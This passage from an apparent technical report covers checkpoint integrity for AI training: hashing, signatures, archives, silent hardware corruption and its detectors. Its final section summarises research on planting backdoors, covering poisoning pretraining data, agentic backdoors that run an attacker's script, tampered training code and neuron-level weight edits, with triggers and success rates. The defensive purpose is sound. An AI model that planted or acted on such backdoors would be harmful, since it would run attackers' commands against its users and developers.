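A plain list of all 85,000 hashes would take only 2.7 megabytes, so a team that always checks whole checkpoints gains little from the tree. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for auditing model fine-tuning. The system uses the simpler method, hashing all the chunks of a tensor in parallel and then hashing the joined results. However, an auditor needs the hashes of all the other chunks to check one chunk against that final hash.

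The tree is more useful when many machines share the work. If 512 processes load the checkpoint, each needs only the signed root and the relevant branches to check its share of about 166 pieces. When a piece fails, the engineers know which 67 megabytes to fetch again from another copy. If fine-tuning changes one piece, the system has to recompute only the hashes between that piece and the root.

### Hashing on the GPU

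Common hash functions such as SHA-256 process a file from start to finish, and each step needs the result of the one before, so computing a single hash uses only one processor core. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters this way took up to 26 seconds, depending on the function. At the same rate, a 5.67-terabyte checkpoint would take nearly five hours.

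A Merkle tree removes most of the waiting, because thousands of GPU cores can each hash a different piece. On the largest model tested, which has 1.6 billion parameters, Gan and Ghodsi's software was up to 269 times as fast as ordinary hashing on a CPU when both used the hash function SHA-3. With SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions, the speedup on the same GPU ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across the models and methods tested. A data-centre GPU reached 52 times on the largest model.

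These comparisons somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage, because the CPU had 64 cores but the baseline hashed the data sequentially. Dividing the pieces among the cores should narrow the gap. Storage speed also sets a limit. If a drive delivers 6.5 gigabytes per second, as in the earlier estimate of 15 minutes per checkpoint, faster hashing can't shorten that time.

PyTorch scatters a model's layers around GPU memory, and copying them into one block before hashing doubles the memory needed. Gan and Ghodsi's fastest method hashes the layers where they are, and needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for the largest model. A slower method also gives a separate hash for each layer, which would suit a fine-tuned model where most layers should be unchanged.

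Hashing a model on the GPU may matter more for security than for speed. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that a program often checks a model on the CPU and then copies it to the GPU, so an attacker could alter it during the copy. Hashing the copy in GPU memory detects such changes, but it doesn't prevent changes after loading.

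For models that don't fit in a GPU's memory, one proposal is to load one chunk at a time, hash it, and free the memory for the next. This checks the whole model but reopens the gap between checking and use, because the program has to load each chunk again to use it. If the model is spread over enough GPUs, each can hash its own share and keep that share in memory.

Gan and Ghodsi sign on the GPU by copying the private key into its memory, which puts the key on the same machine as the training code and all its libraries. A separate signing service would be safer, and it would need to receive only the 32-byte root.

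An ordinary hash of a dataset changes when training shuffles the items. Gan and Ghodsi instead add up the hashes of the individual items, discarding anything that overflows a fixed length. The total is the same in any order, and a team can remove an item by subtracting its hash. The hashes have to be long enough that nobody can find a different set of items with the same total. With small batches, checking took 13% of the time spent preparing an image dataset, compared with 41% on the CPU. But the total is complete only after a full pass through the data, so a team that relied on it alone would discover an altered item after the model had trained on it.

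### Random damage and a single altered piece

Reading every stored checkpoint in full takes a lot of resources, so a team might check a random sample of pieces. How well this works depends on what the team is looking for.

Suppose a failing storage system has damaged 1% of the 85,000 pieces. The chance that 299 randomly chosen pieces are all undamaged is 0.99^299, or about 5%, so checking them will detect the damage with about 95% probability. This is the same calculation as for 299 successful restores. It doesn't matter whether the damage is scattered or all on one disk, as long as the pieces are chosen at random. The sample is 20 gigabytes, which a fast drive can read in about three seconds.

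If someone has altered a single piece, the chance that it is among the 299 is 299/85,000, or about 0.35%. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the team would have to read 95% of the checkpoint.

| What happened to the checkpoint | Chance that 299 random pieces reveal it |
|---|---|
| Damage to 1% of the pieces (850) | 95% |
| Damage to 0.1% of the pieces (85) | 26% |
| A change to one piece | 0.35% |

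An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only a small part of a model. At 16 bits per parameter, the model that Fogel and colleagues attacked would fill about 5,200 pieces, and the six tensors they changed would take up 66 megabytes. If those tensors fell within two pieces, a random sample of 299 pieces would have an 11% chance of including at least one of the two.

Accidental damage can be as small as a single flipped bit, which is as hard to find by sampling as a deliberate change to one piece. Sampling is therefore useful for monitoring a storage system but can't show that a particular checkpoint is intact. Loading a checkpoint means reading all of it anyway, so the team should hash every piece then.

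Between loads, checking the archive in order is better than repeatedly checking random samples. At 299 pieces a day, checking in order covers the whole checkpoint in 285 days. Fresh random samples of the same size would need about 850 days for a 95% chance of finding a single altered piece.

### Keeping copies sound for years

Disks lose data even when idle. A hash can reveal the loss but can't repair it, so an archive also needs a second copy or other redundancy, and a routine that periodically reads everything. When a piece fails its hash check, the system fetches the same piece from the other copy and checks it against the manifest before writing it back. Without the manifest, the system could detect that the two copies differed but couldn't determine which was correct.

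The interval between checks matters because the archive permanently loses data only if both copies of a piece fail before anyone repairs the first. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of going bad in any month, independently of the other. If the team checks and repairs the archive monthly, the chance of losing any of the 85,000 pieces is 85,000 × (10⁻⁶)², or about 1 in 12 million per month, which adds up to about 1 in 100,000 over ten years. If the team doesn't check for ten years, each copy is about 120 times as likely to be bad, and the chance of losing any piece is about 1 in 800.

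The failure rate is invented, and the weak point of the calculation is the assumption that copies fail independently. Two copies on the same model of disk, under the same software and administrator, can easily fail together.

Repair is also risky because a repair program has permission to overwrite backups. A bug in the program, or an intruder who controls it, could spread bad data to every copy. Write-once storage protects against this by preventing anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. In the strictest versions, not even the account's owner can make that date earlier. The coding agents that deleted production databases together with their backups could not have deleted copies locked this way. To repair a damaged file in write-once storage, the system has to write a new copy and leave the old one in place.

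Write-once storage preserves whatever it receives, including a checkpoint that was already corrupt or poisoned. It also can't stop someone from saving a new, altered checkpoint and pointing the restore script at it, so the team still needs the signed record of which snapshot to use. Cost limits how much a team can lock. If a run saves 155 checkpoints a day, the team might lock only one of them and let the others expire.

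Locks, logs and signatures add little protection if one person controls all of them. An administrator who can write to the archive, use the signing key and edit the list of approved snapshots could replace a checkpoint without leaving a trace. The team should divide these powers among people who use separate accounts, and require two of them to approve any change to the retention dates. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommends a signed, append-only record of data changes, so that no single party can alter the data without detection. The agencies accept that a developer may still have to delete old material, so someone must hold that power, and the record should show when they use it.

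### When keys and algorithms age

A signature can still be trusted after the signing key's certificate expires, but only if the team can show that it signed before the expiry date. The date in the manifest is not enough evidence, because anyone who still has the old key can sign a new manifest and backdate it.

A trusted timestamp provides evidence that a checkpoint's signed manifest existed by a given time. The team sends the manifest's hash to an independent service, which adds the current time and signs both. The service never sees the checkpoint. An entry in a transparency log can provide the same evidence if the log records when it received the entry.

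Timestamps become essential when someone steals a signing key. Suppose a thief copies the key on March 1 and the team finds out on June 1. Without timestamps, every signature from that key is in doubt, even those dated years earlier, because the thief could have backdated a forgery. With timestamps, the team can still trust signatures made before March 1. For manifests signed between the theft and its discovery, it needs other evidence, such as a copy that a different administrator saved at the time. If nobody can tell when the theft happened, the team has to assume the earliest plausible date.

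Hash functions and signature schemes can also weaken over time, with different consequences. If a signature scheme breaks, attackers can forge new manifests, but the hashes in a genuine manifest still identify the right files. If a hash function weakens, the first practical attack is usually a collision, in which someone constructs two files with the same hash. An insider could prepare a harmless file and a harmful one this way, have the harmless one signed, and later replace it with the harmful one, but a collision doesn't let an outsider replace an existing checkpoint.

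In either case, the team should renew its evidence while the old algorithm is still sound:

1. Verify the old signature and timestamp.
2. If the hash function is changing, read every file, check it against the old hash and compute a new one.
3. Write a new manifest that includes the old manifest with its signature and timestamp.
4. Sign the new manifest with the new algorithm and get a fresh timestamp.

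Suppose a team signs a checkpoint's manifest in 2026, the signature scheme is broken in 2033, and the team opens the checkpoint in 2035. A newer signature and timestamp added in 2030 would show that the manifest existed before anyone could forge it. If the team waits until 2035 to add them, the new signature shows only what the files contain in that year.

Renewing only the signature is quick, because the team has to process only the manifests. Changing the hash function means reading the whole archive. Reading 1,000 checkpoints of 5.67 terabytes each at 6.5 gigabytes per second, the speed of one drive, would take about ten days, and older checkpoints on slow storage could take far longer.

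In 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training data, because a large quantum computer could forge signatures made with the older methods in common use.

NIST published two standards for such signatures in August 2024. The main one, ML-DSA, is based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). NIST presented the other, SLH-DSA, which is based on hash functions, as a backup in case someone finds a weakness in ML-DSA.

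A developer that moves to the new standards should keep its existing signatures, because the renewed evidence builds on them. It should also list which algorithms protect each archive and practise renewing the evidence on one old checkpoint. For copies that must last decades, it could sign each manifest twice, once with each standard, so that a flaw in one standard would not invalidate the other signature.

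## Can a checkpoint be wrong when every byte matches?

A checkpoint's hashes and signatures can all be valid while the numbers inside are wrong, because silent data corruption (SDC) can happen before the system computes the hashes.

### How one wrong number reaches every machine

Large training runs use data parallelism, in which many groups of processors hold the same weights and work on different examples. An error in one group can spread to all the others in a single training step:

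1. Each group computes a gradient from its own examples, and one faulty processor gets a number wrong.
2. The groups average their gradients, so all of them receive the same wrong average.
3. Adam uses that average to update its two moments and the weights on every machine.
4. The system saves the weights and moments in the next checkpoint, hashes the files and signs the manifest.

Suppose 1,000 groups should each compute a gradient of 0.002 for a certain weight, but a faulty processor in one group produces 8. The average is then about 0.01, five times too large. All 1,000 groups apply it, so their weights are wrong but identical. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that comparing the weights and optimizer state across machines, which some engineers recommend, doesn't address errors that have already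 spread through the averaging.

The error also stays in Adam's moments. With β₂ = 0.999, 37% of its contribution to the average squared gradient remains after 1,000 steps, which makes Adam's later updates to that weight too small.

An extreme error can waste a whole training step. Developers usually limit the overall size of the gradient to keep training stable. If the size exceeds a limit L, the software multiplies the gradient by L divided by that size. If one wrong number makes the size infinite, the multiplier is zero, and the software discards every machine's work for that step. Adam then updates the weights using only its averages from earlier steps. Altenbernd and colleagues found this problem on a single GPU. They expect it to waste more work in a run with thousands of GPUs, but didn't test that.

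### How often hardware makes such errors

Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that silent errors would affect its training every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to such errors. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both figures.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a program that looked for silent errors during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or about one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs, which is close to the Gemini team's estimate. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss.

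Every fault that AEGIS found recurred on the same GPU, anywhere from a few seconds to several days later. This suggests damaged hardware rather than chance events such as cosmic rays. Thirteen of the incidents occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second, as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs.

Testing GPUs before deployment misses many defects. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of the defects, and about 40% appeared roughly a year after the GPUs entered service. Many of these GPUs failed only on particular operations or ranges of numbers, and standard stress tests missed more than 60% of them. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong.

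Error-correcting memory doesn't help much either, because it repairs stored bits and doesn't check arithmetic. It can also fail to repair stored bits. In one of Lei and colleagues' cases, a single bit in GPU memory flipped between two uses of a number, and the error correction didn't respond.

Zheng and colleagues describe how engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss jumped in six of them, but not always at the same step. A software fault would normally recur at the same point. K2-Horizon's repeated failures, by contrast, nearly all came within a few steps of each other, so a random hardware error is a less likely cause.

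The rarer the visible symptoms, the more bad checkpoints build up before anyone notices. If a fault visibly changes the loss in 1% of steps, Zheng and colleagues expect it to be noticed after about 100 steps and to spoil about one checkpoint. At 0.01%, they expect it to be noticed after about 10,000 steps and to spoil at least ten.

### What faulty machines do to a model

To see how real faults affect training, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent errors and paired each with a healthy one. Each pair trained the same model with the same settings. A compiler fixed the order of all calculations, and the healthy machines all gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

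In a test of the model's main calculations, three of the 15 machines made no errors, while the worst got almost 3% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. The resulting error in the gradient was small, reaching only 5.1% of the gradient's size in the worst step on the worst machine.

Ma and colleagues then let the errors build up over many steps. The loss on every faulty machine stayed nearly identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights drifted steadily apart. One machine made no errors until step 450, and its weights began to drift quickly after that. Most machines' weights drifted at similar speeds, although some machines made errors far more often than others. A small error apparently sends training down a different path, and normal training then widens the gap.

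Training on a faulty machine can still produce a good model. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy one. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one task, a faulty machine's loss jumped near the end of training, and the final model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 90.8% right. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered.

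A numerically incorrect checkpoint may still hold a usable model, so a normal loss doesn't show that the checkpoint is correct. Even an error that leaves the model usable matters if the team needs to reproduce a run exactly.

Ma and colleagues trained each model entirely on one faulty machine, which makes the effects easier to see than in a run with one faulty machine among thousands. But their training runs from scratch were short, so they may have missed serious damage. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real faulty hardware, found that the damage depended strongly on how stable training was. Invalid values appeared during the training of larger models.

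### Which errors fade and which persist

Real faults are hard to control, so other researchers add errors deliberately. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs to a GPU's matrix multiplications. A computer stores a number in a form like 1.5 × 2⁻²⁰, with separate bits for the 1.5 and for the exponent, −20. Flipping one of the bits for the 1.5 changes the number by at most half its value, but flipping an exponent bit can multiply it by 65,536 or more. In their first test, only flips in exponent bits measurably changed the loss.

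They also found that errors did much more damage in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, than in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions. For the main test, they chose backward-pass errors with large effects. Faults began about once every 100 steps, lasted one to five steps each, and continued through 10,000 steps of training. The final losses were:

| Model size (parameters) | No faults | With faults | With faults and recomputation |
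|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The faults set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps in total, or about 30 to 40 steps per fault. To prevent this, Altenbernd and colleagues monitored how large Adam's updates were. When that changed suddenly, especially if the gradient also jumped, the software recomputed the latest step. This brought the loss back to normal at all three sizes and slowed training by only about 1%.

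If the software detects the error in time, it can be kept out of every checkpoint. But Altenbernd and colleagues turned the faults off during recomputation, whereas a damaged GPU might make another error at that stage. Their detector looks for unusually large updates, so it might also miss gradient errors as small as those on Ma and colleagues' machines.

An error with little immediate effect can still do lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into different parts of two small language models. In a model's attention layers, numbers called queries and keys determine which words the model takes into account, and numbers called values carry information from those words. Errors in the values, or in the layers that process each word separately, caused large jumps in the loss that faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the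 loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end. Errors in the backward pass did similar damage in almost every location.

This seems to conflict with Altenbernd and colleagues' finding that forward-pass errors had little effect, but Xia and colleagues could measure smaller differences. Xia and colleagues' fault-free runs had final losses that differed by less than 0.0005. Altenbernd and colleagues compared runs with different random starting points, whose losses varied by about 0.006.

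TrainSDC, the protection that Xia and colleagues built, checks for errors in the queries and keys by computing them twice and comparing fingerprints of the results. For other forward-pass errors, it checks whether the numbers on one GPU grow much more or less than those on the others. If either check fails, the software redoes the step.

TrainSDC multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same amount afterwards. This doesn't change a correct gradient, but it changes which of its exponent bits are 1 during the pass. Take a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth. Without scaling, flipping one of its exponent bits from 0 to 1 turns it into 2⁻⁴, or about 0.06, which is far too large. With scaling, the same bit is already 1, so flipping it makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, and the model loses only a tiny contribution to its update.

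Xia and colleagues tested the system on models with 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, injecting errors at almost every training step. With ten wrong numbers per fault, the errors raised the models' perplexity by 4.0 and 5.4 without protection and left it practically unchanged with protection. With 100,000 wrong numbers per fault, training broke down without protection, but perplexity rose by less than 0.2 with it. The protection slowed training by 1.65% on the larger model and 6.76% on the smaller one.

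The tests covered only brief faults that didn't recur when the software repeated a calculation. A GPU that makes the same mistake twice would pass the comparison of queries and keys. The check on other forward-pass errors also missed most of the small ones. In a separate test with ten wrong numbers at a time, it caught 17 of 48 on the larger model and 7 of 48 on the smaller one.

### Finding the faulty processor in a live run

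Lei and colleagues' AEGIS program checks the calculations of the training run itself. One of its methods uses a checksum for matrix multiplication. If a row (2, 3) multiplies a matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2), the result is (17, 14), which adds up to 31. Adding up each row of the matrix first gives 5 and 7, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 is also 31. If the GPU produces (17, 15) instead, the result adds up to 32, and the totals don't match. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

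Ma and colleagues had found such checksums unreliable. Lei and colleagues explain that rounding the results to 16 bits can hide real errors. GPUs usually add up the products at 32-bit precision before rounding, so AEGIS computes the checksum from the 32-bit sums. In their tests, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger for checksums of the rounded results to detect them at a similar rate.

The other method relies on computation that training systems already repeat. To save memory, many systems discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the original and recomputed results. This method detected 12 of the 18 incidents at ByteDance.

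AEGIS slowed ByteDance's production training by just 0.86%, partly because it applied the checksums to only a sample of the calculations. Other tests found one more faulty GPU, which had made an error in a part of training that AEGIS didn't cover. Lei and colleagues accept that other errors may have gone unnoticed.

Zheng and colleagues' program, SDCHunter, runs after engineers notice a problem. It divides the parallel groups into two halves, gives both the same data and compares hashes of their intermediate results. This takes fewer than 100 steps, and training can resume within an hour without the suspect machines. The program has found 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance. The comparison works because the company makes its production training deterministic, which reportedly slows training by less than 0.01%.

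Finding the faulty GPU doesn't show when it first made an error. SDCHunter resumes training from the latest verified checkpoint, so the team also needs a way to verify checkpoints during the run.

### How SCOUT certifies a checkpoint

Wang's system, SCOUT, compares processors that hold the same part of the model in different parallel groups. These processors normally work on different examples, but at set intervals SCOUT gives them all the same input and random-number state. Each then runs the same calculation and computes a 64-bit fingerprint of the result. If more than half of the fingerprints match, SCOUT flags any processor with a different one. Identifying a faulty processor takes at least three, because a mismatch between two doesn't show which is wrong. Large runs often have many more. For the largest Llama 3, 128 processors held each part of the model.

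A clean check is evidence that the processors work, but it doesn't test whether their weights are correct. If an error has already spread through the averaging, all the processors hold the same wrong weights, so their results still match. SCOUT therefore provides only indirect evidence that a checkpoint is correct. If no processor makes errors in tests around the time of the save, the saved values are probably correct.

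In an ordinary (dense) model, the calculations have the same shape at every step, and Wang certifies a checkpoint if it follows a single clean check. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to check. They send each token to only a few of their many small networks, called experts. The number of tokens an expert receives keeps changing, which can change how the GPU does the calculation. A faulty GPU might give the right result for 128 tokens and the wrong one for 512.

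Testing every possible number would take too long. One configuration had 3,457, but Wang found 16 that together covered every recorded way the GPU did the work. SCOUT runs the K tests in such a list one at a time, and a cycle is one pass through the list.

A mixture-of-experts checkpoint can have three roles:

- The latest checkpoint is the newest complete one in memory.
- The candidate is a checkpoint that SCOUT has written to permanent storage at the end of a clean cycle.
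- The verified checkpoint is a former candidate that has been followed by another clean cycle.

One clean cycle isn't enough to verify a checkpoint because a GPU can develop a fault after the test that would have exposed it. Suppose there are 20 tests, SCOUT runs one every 50 steps, and only test 3 can expose a certain fault. Test 3 passes at step 150. At step 400, the GPU develops the fault and corrupts the weights. The remaining tests pass, so SCOUT saves a corrupted candidate when the cycle ends at step 1,000. Test 3 runs again at step 1,150 and exposes the fault before the candidate is verified. The run then goes back to an older verified checkpoint.

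### How old the newest verified checkpoint is

With one test every I steps, a cycle takes KI steps. A candidate saved at step s becomes verified at step s + KI, when it is KI steps old. It remains the newest verified checkpoint until the next candidate replaces it at step s + 2KI, when it is 2KI steps old. After the first verification, the newest verified checkpoint is therefore always between KI and 2KI steps old.

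With K = 20 and I = 50, that is 1,000 to 2,000 steps. If errors are equally likely to be detected at any point in a cycle, returning to the verified checkpoint loses 1,500 steps on average, or just over four hours at ten seconds per step. A run that saves every 250 steps, as the largest K2-Horizon run did, would discard roughly four to eight newer checkpoints. It would also need to keep each candidate checkpoint until the second cycle finishes.

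Testing every ten steps would reduce the age to between 200 and 400 steps but take five times as much computing. Wang estimates that testing a dense model adds a fraction V/(IN) to training time, where V is the number of versions of the input in each test, I is the number of steps between tests and N is the number of similar layers. With V = 3, I = 20 and N = 50, this is 0.3%. Wang hasn't measured the slowdown in a full training run.

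After some failures, the run can resume from the latest checkpoint instead of the verified one. If a GPU is only slow, SCOUT uses the latest checkpoint. After most other failures, it runs all K tests at once and uses the latest checkpoint if they all pass, because every test has then been run after that checkpoint was saved. If a machine is unreachable, SCOUT can't test it and uses the verified checkpoint.

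### What SCOUT's tests cover

Wang tested SCOUT on 16 GPUs in two machines, with a three-layer model. In the nine main tests, SCOUT had to recover a checkpoint, exclude a corrupted one, or identify a slow GPU, with each task tested under three ways of dividing the training among GPUs. It succeeded in all nine. The restored state matched the saved state bit for bit, though this alone doesn't rule out the other faults a resume test checks for.

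Wang also tested the full sequence on eight GPUs, with a cycle of only two tests. SCOUT made the checkpoint from step 2 a candidate and verified it at step 4. Wang injected an error at step 5, and SCOUT restored the step 2 checkpoint, which was three steps old, within the expected range of two to four.

In a larger set of tests on dense models, SCOUT traced all 344 injected numerical errors to the right GPU, including 64 that were almost too small to notice. It raised no false alarms in 30 fault-free runs. By the formula for a series of successful restores, that result rules out only false-alarm rates above about 9.5% per run. A team would need many more fault-free runs before relying on SCOUT in a run that lasts months.

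Wang injected all of these errors through software, and it is not yet known how well SCOUT finds real hardware faults in a large cluster. SCOUT also needs several processors that hold the same part of the model, and most of them have to be healthy. If they all make the same mistake, their results match and the check passes. The check would also miss deliberate tampering with the model, because healthy processors compute matching results from the altered weights.

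SCOUT is also likely to miss faults that rarely cause errors. Some of Zheng and colleagues' defective GPUs made an error every time they repeated a calculation, but others made one as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Suppose a GPU makes an error once in 10,000 attempts, and training steps and SCOUT's tests are equally likely to trigger it. Over 1,000 training steps, the chance of at least one error is 9.5%. The 20 tests in the same period have only a 0.2% chance of exposing the fault, so a corrupted checkpoint would almost certainly be marked as verified. AEGIS has a better chance of catching such errors because it checks far more of the run's own calculations.

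## How could someone plant hidden behaviour in a stored model or dataset?

An attacker can plant hidden behaviour in a model or dataset before the developer saves and signs it, while it is in storage, or when a program loads it. The timing matters because a hash or signature reveals only changes made after the developer computed it.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Properties the copy loses | Would a hash or signature reveal it? |
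|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned source data | A way to publish or supply text that the developer will collect | Free of planted behaviour | No |
| Altered training code | Write access to the code or training machines | Free of planted behaviour, numerically correct | Not by checking the checkpoint; checking the code against a signed version might |
| Edited dataset files | Write access to the stored dataset | Free of planted behaviour, unchanged | Yes, if the developer signed the dataset before the edit |
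| Edited weights | Write access to the stored model | Free of planted behaviour, unchanged, numerically correct | Yes, if the developer signed the model before the edit |
| Code hidden in a model file | A way to supply or replace a file that the developer loads | Free of planted behaviour; also unchanged, if someone adds the code to a saved file | Only if someone added the code after signing |

An edited dataset is easy to detect before a model trains on it. After training, the developer can still find the edit in the dataset, but not by checking the new checkpoint's hash and signature, which will be valid.

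### Poisoned training data

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn it into an assistant or an agent. An attacker can try to influence pretraining just by publishing text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

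Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions measured how much poisoned text an attack needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough for the attack to work and 100 were not.

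The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Because the larger models trained on more clean text, this was 0.0035% of the data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data. A share of 0.1% would be 260 million tokens for the largest model.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two other experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, it made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

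Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and it does little harm compared with stealing data or running malicious programs. In its summary of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that attackers may find it harder to get their documents into the training data than to write them. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made the model switch languages.

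Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through both stages in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data of three models, then trained each on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. In one version, the trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could easily come up in normal work at that company.

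When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The agent with 1.7 billion parameters did so on 51.9% of prompts, and the one with 0.6 billion on 13.1%. These figures overstate the risk in any single attempt, because an agent that produced the command in only 8% of attempts on every prompt would score about 93%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it, the largest agent scored 10.5%.

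The main test used about 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than the 250 documents contained. The largest agent still sometimes produced the command when the poisoned share was only 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 250 documents. But an attack that only sometimes works is a much weaker result than one that reliably produces gibberish.

The backdoor was hard to detect in the pretrained checkpoint because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format that agents use. It appeared after the first stage of clean post-training. A developer could therefore test the pretrained checkpoint for this behaviour, find almost nothing and store the checkpoint as a trusted base for future agents. General ability tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a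 clean one.

### Altered training code and the ByteDance case

An insider who can change the training code can plant hidden behaviour without touching the stored dataset. The code could add training examples or alter the weights before each save, and the checkpoint would still get a valid signature. To find the change, the developer would have to compare the code that ran, including its libraries, with a reviewed version.

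In a well-known case of insider tampering, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with training tasks for a research project. According to the translated statement in Futurism, the interference didn't affect ByteDance's commercial projects or its large models. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, adds that ByteDance denied online claims of damage to work on 8,000 GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars, calling them "seriously exaggerated".

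Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, report that ByteDance alleged in an internal memo in November that the intern had tampered with code in June and July because of dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources. ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan. The intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the investigations, according to an unnamed source cited in South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*.

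Other claims, which ByteDance hasn't confirmed, go further. Wu, a reporter for TechNode, relays a report in the Chinese outlet Jiemian that the intern exploited a weakness in Hugging Face to put destructive code into shared models. An online document, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, alleges that the intern used checkpoints to create hidden logins, altered colleagues' trained weights, and attended debugging meetings to learn how to improve the attack. In *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to users of the training software PyTorch, mikaylagawarecki has since repeated the claim about checkpoints as an example of why loading files can be dangerous.

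These accounts would call for different checks. If the intern altered only the training code, as ByteDance alleges, every checkpoint could have had a valid hash. If the intern also changed colleagues' saved weights, comparing them with earlier hashes would have revealed it. ByteDance's account describes sabotage of training rather than the planting of a backdoor. Sabotage can look like faulty hardware or an ordinary software bug, and Jiemian reported that engineers couldn't find the cause of the unstable training.

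Yicai quotes an industry insider who blamed ByteDance for failing to separate permissions properly. Separating permissions limits what one person can alter, but someone whose job is to write training code still needs access to it. Having a second person review each change would help more in that case.

### Edits to a stored model

An attacker who can write to the stored weights can plant a backdoor without retraining the model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by changing fewer than ten neurons. A neuron is a small unit in the model that responds to certain patterns in the input and makes certain outputs more likely. The attack, called Lazarus, rewrites a few neurons that do almost nothing on ordinary text so that they become active when a trigger is present. Each one then makes the model more likely to output one token of the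 attacker's command.

Zeng and colleagues changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of a model with 8 billion parameters, using 23 examples. The altered model predicted the attacker's full text in at least 98.8% of the test cases with the trigger and in none of those without it. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was harder to alter: changing six neurons gave a success rate of 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400.

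Each neuron has three lists of weights. If each list has 4,096 numbers, a common size for an 8-billion-parameter model, seven neurons have about 86,000 weights, or 0.001% of the model. An attacker may need only a very short command, because it can download a much longer program.

Ordinary tests could easily miss such an edit. One altered version of Qwen3.6-27B completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that chance could explain. Zeng and colleagues measured attack success by checking the model's predictions on recorded sessions, without letting triggered agents act freely, so the 98.8% isn't the success rate of a complete attack. One edit trained for agent programs with different command formats succeeded in 40.0% of cases on a format that wasn't included in its training.

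The attack may not require much expertise. Zeng and colleagues say that Anthropic's Claude Code found the central idea on its own in February 2026.

An insider who can write to a model's weights before deployment could plant hidden behaviour. Signed manifests can help, but they don't show whether a model was safe when someone signed it. Inspecting the weights can expose many Lazarus edits, though not all.

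The BadEngram attack changed a different part of the model, which controls its use of a table of learned values, to make the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Fogel and colleagues trained a separate altered model for each of two sets of such requests. With the trigger, the models gave harmful answers to 47.8% of one set and 64.0% of the other, compared with 0.9% and 0% without it.

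Some designs keep the table in separate files on cheaper storage. Fogel and colleagues argue that companies may guard these files less carefully than the main weights, partly because they expect to update the files often. A backup plan should therefore protect the table and the weights equally and record which versions belong together.

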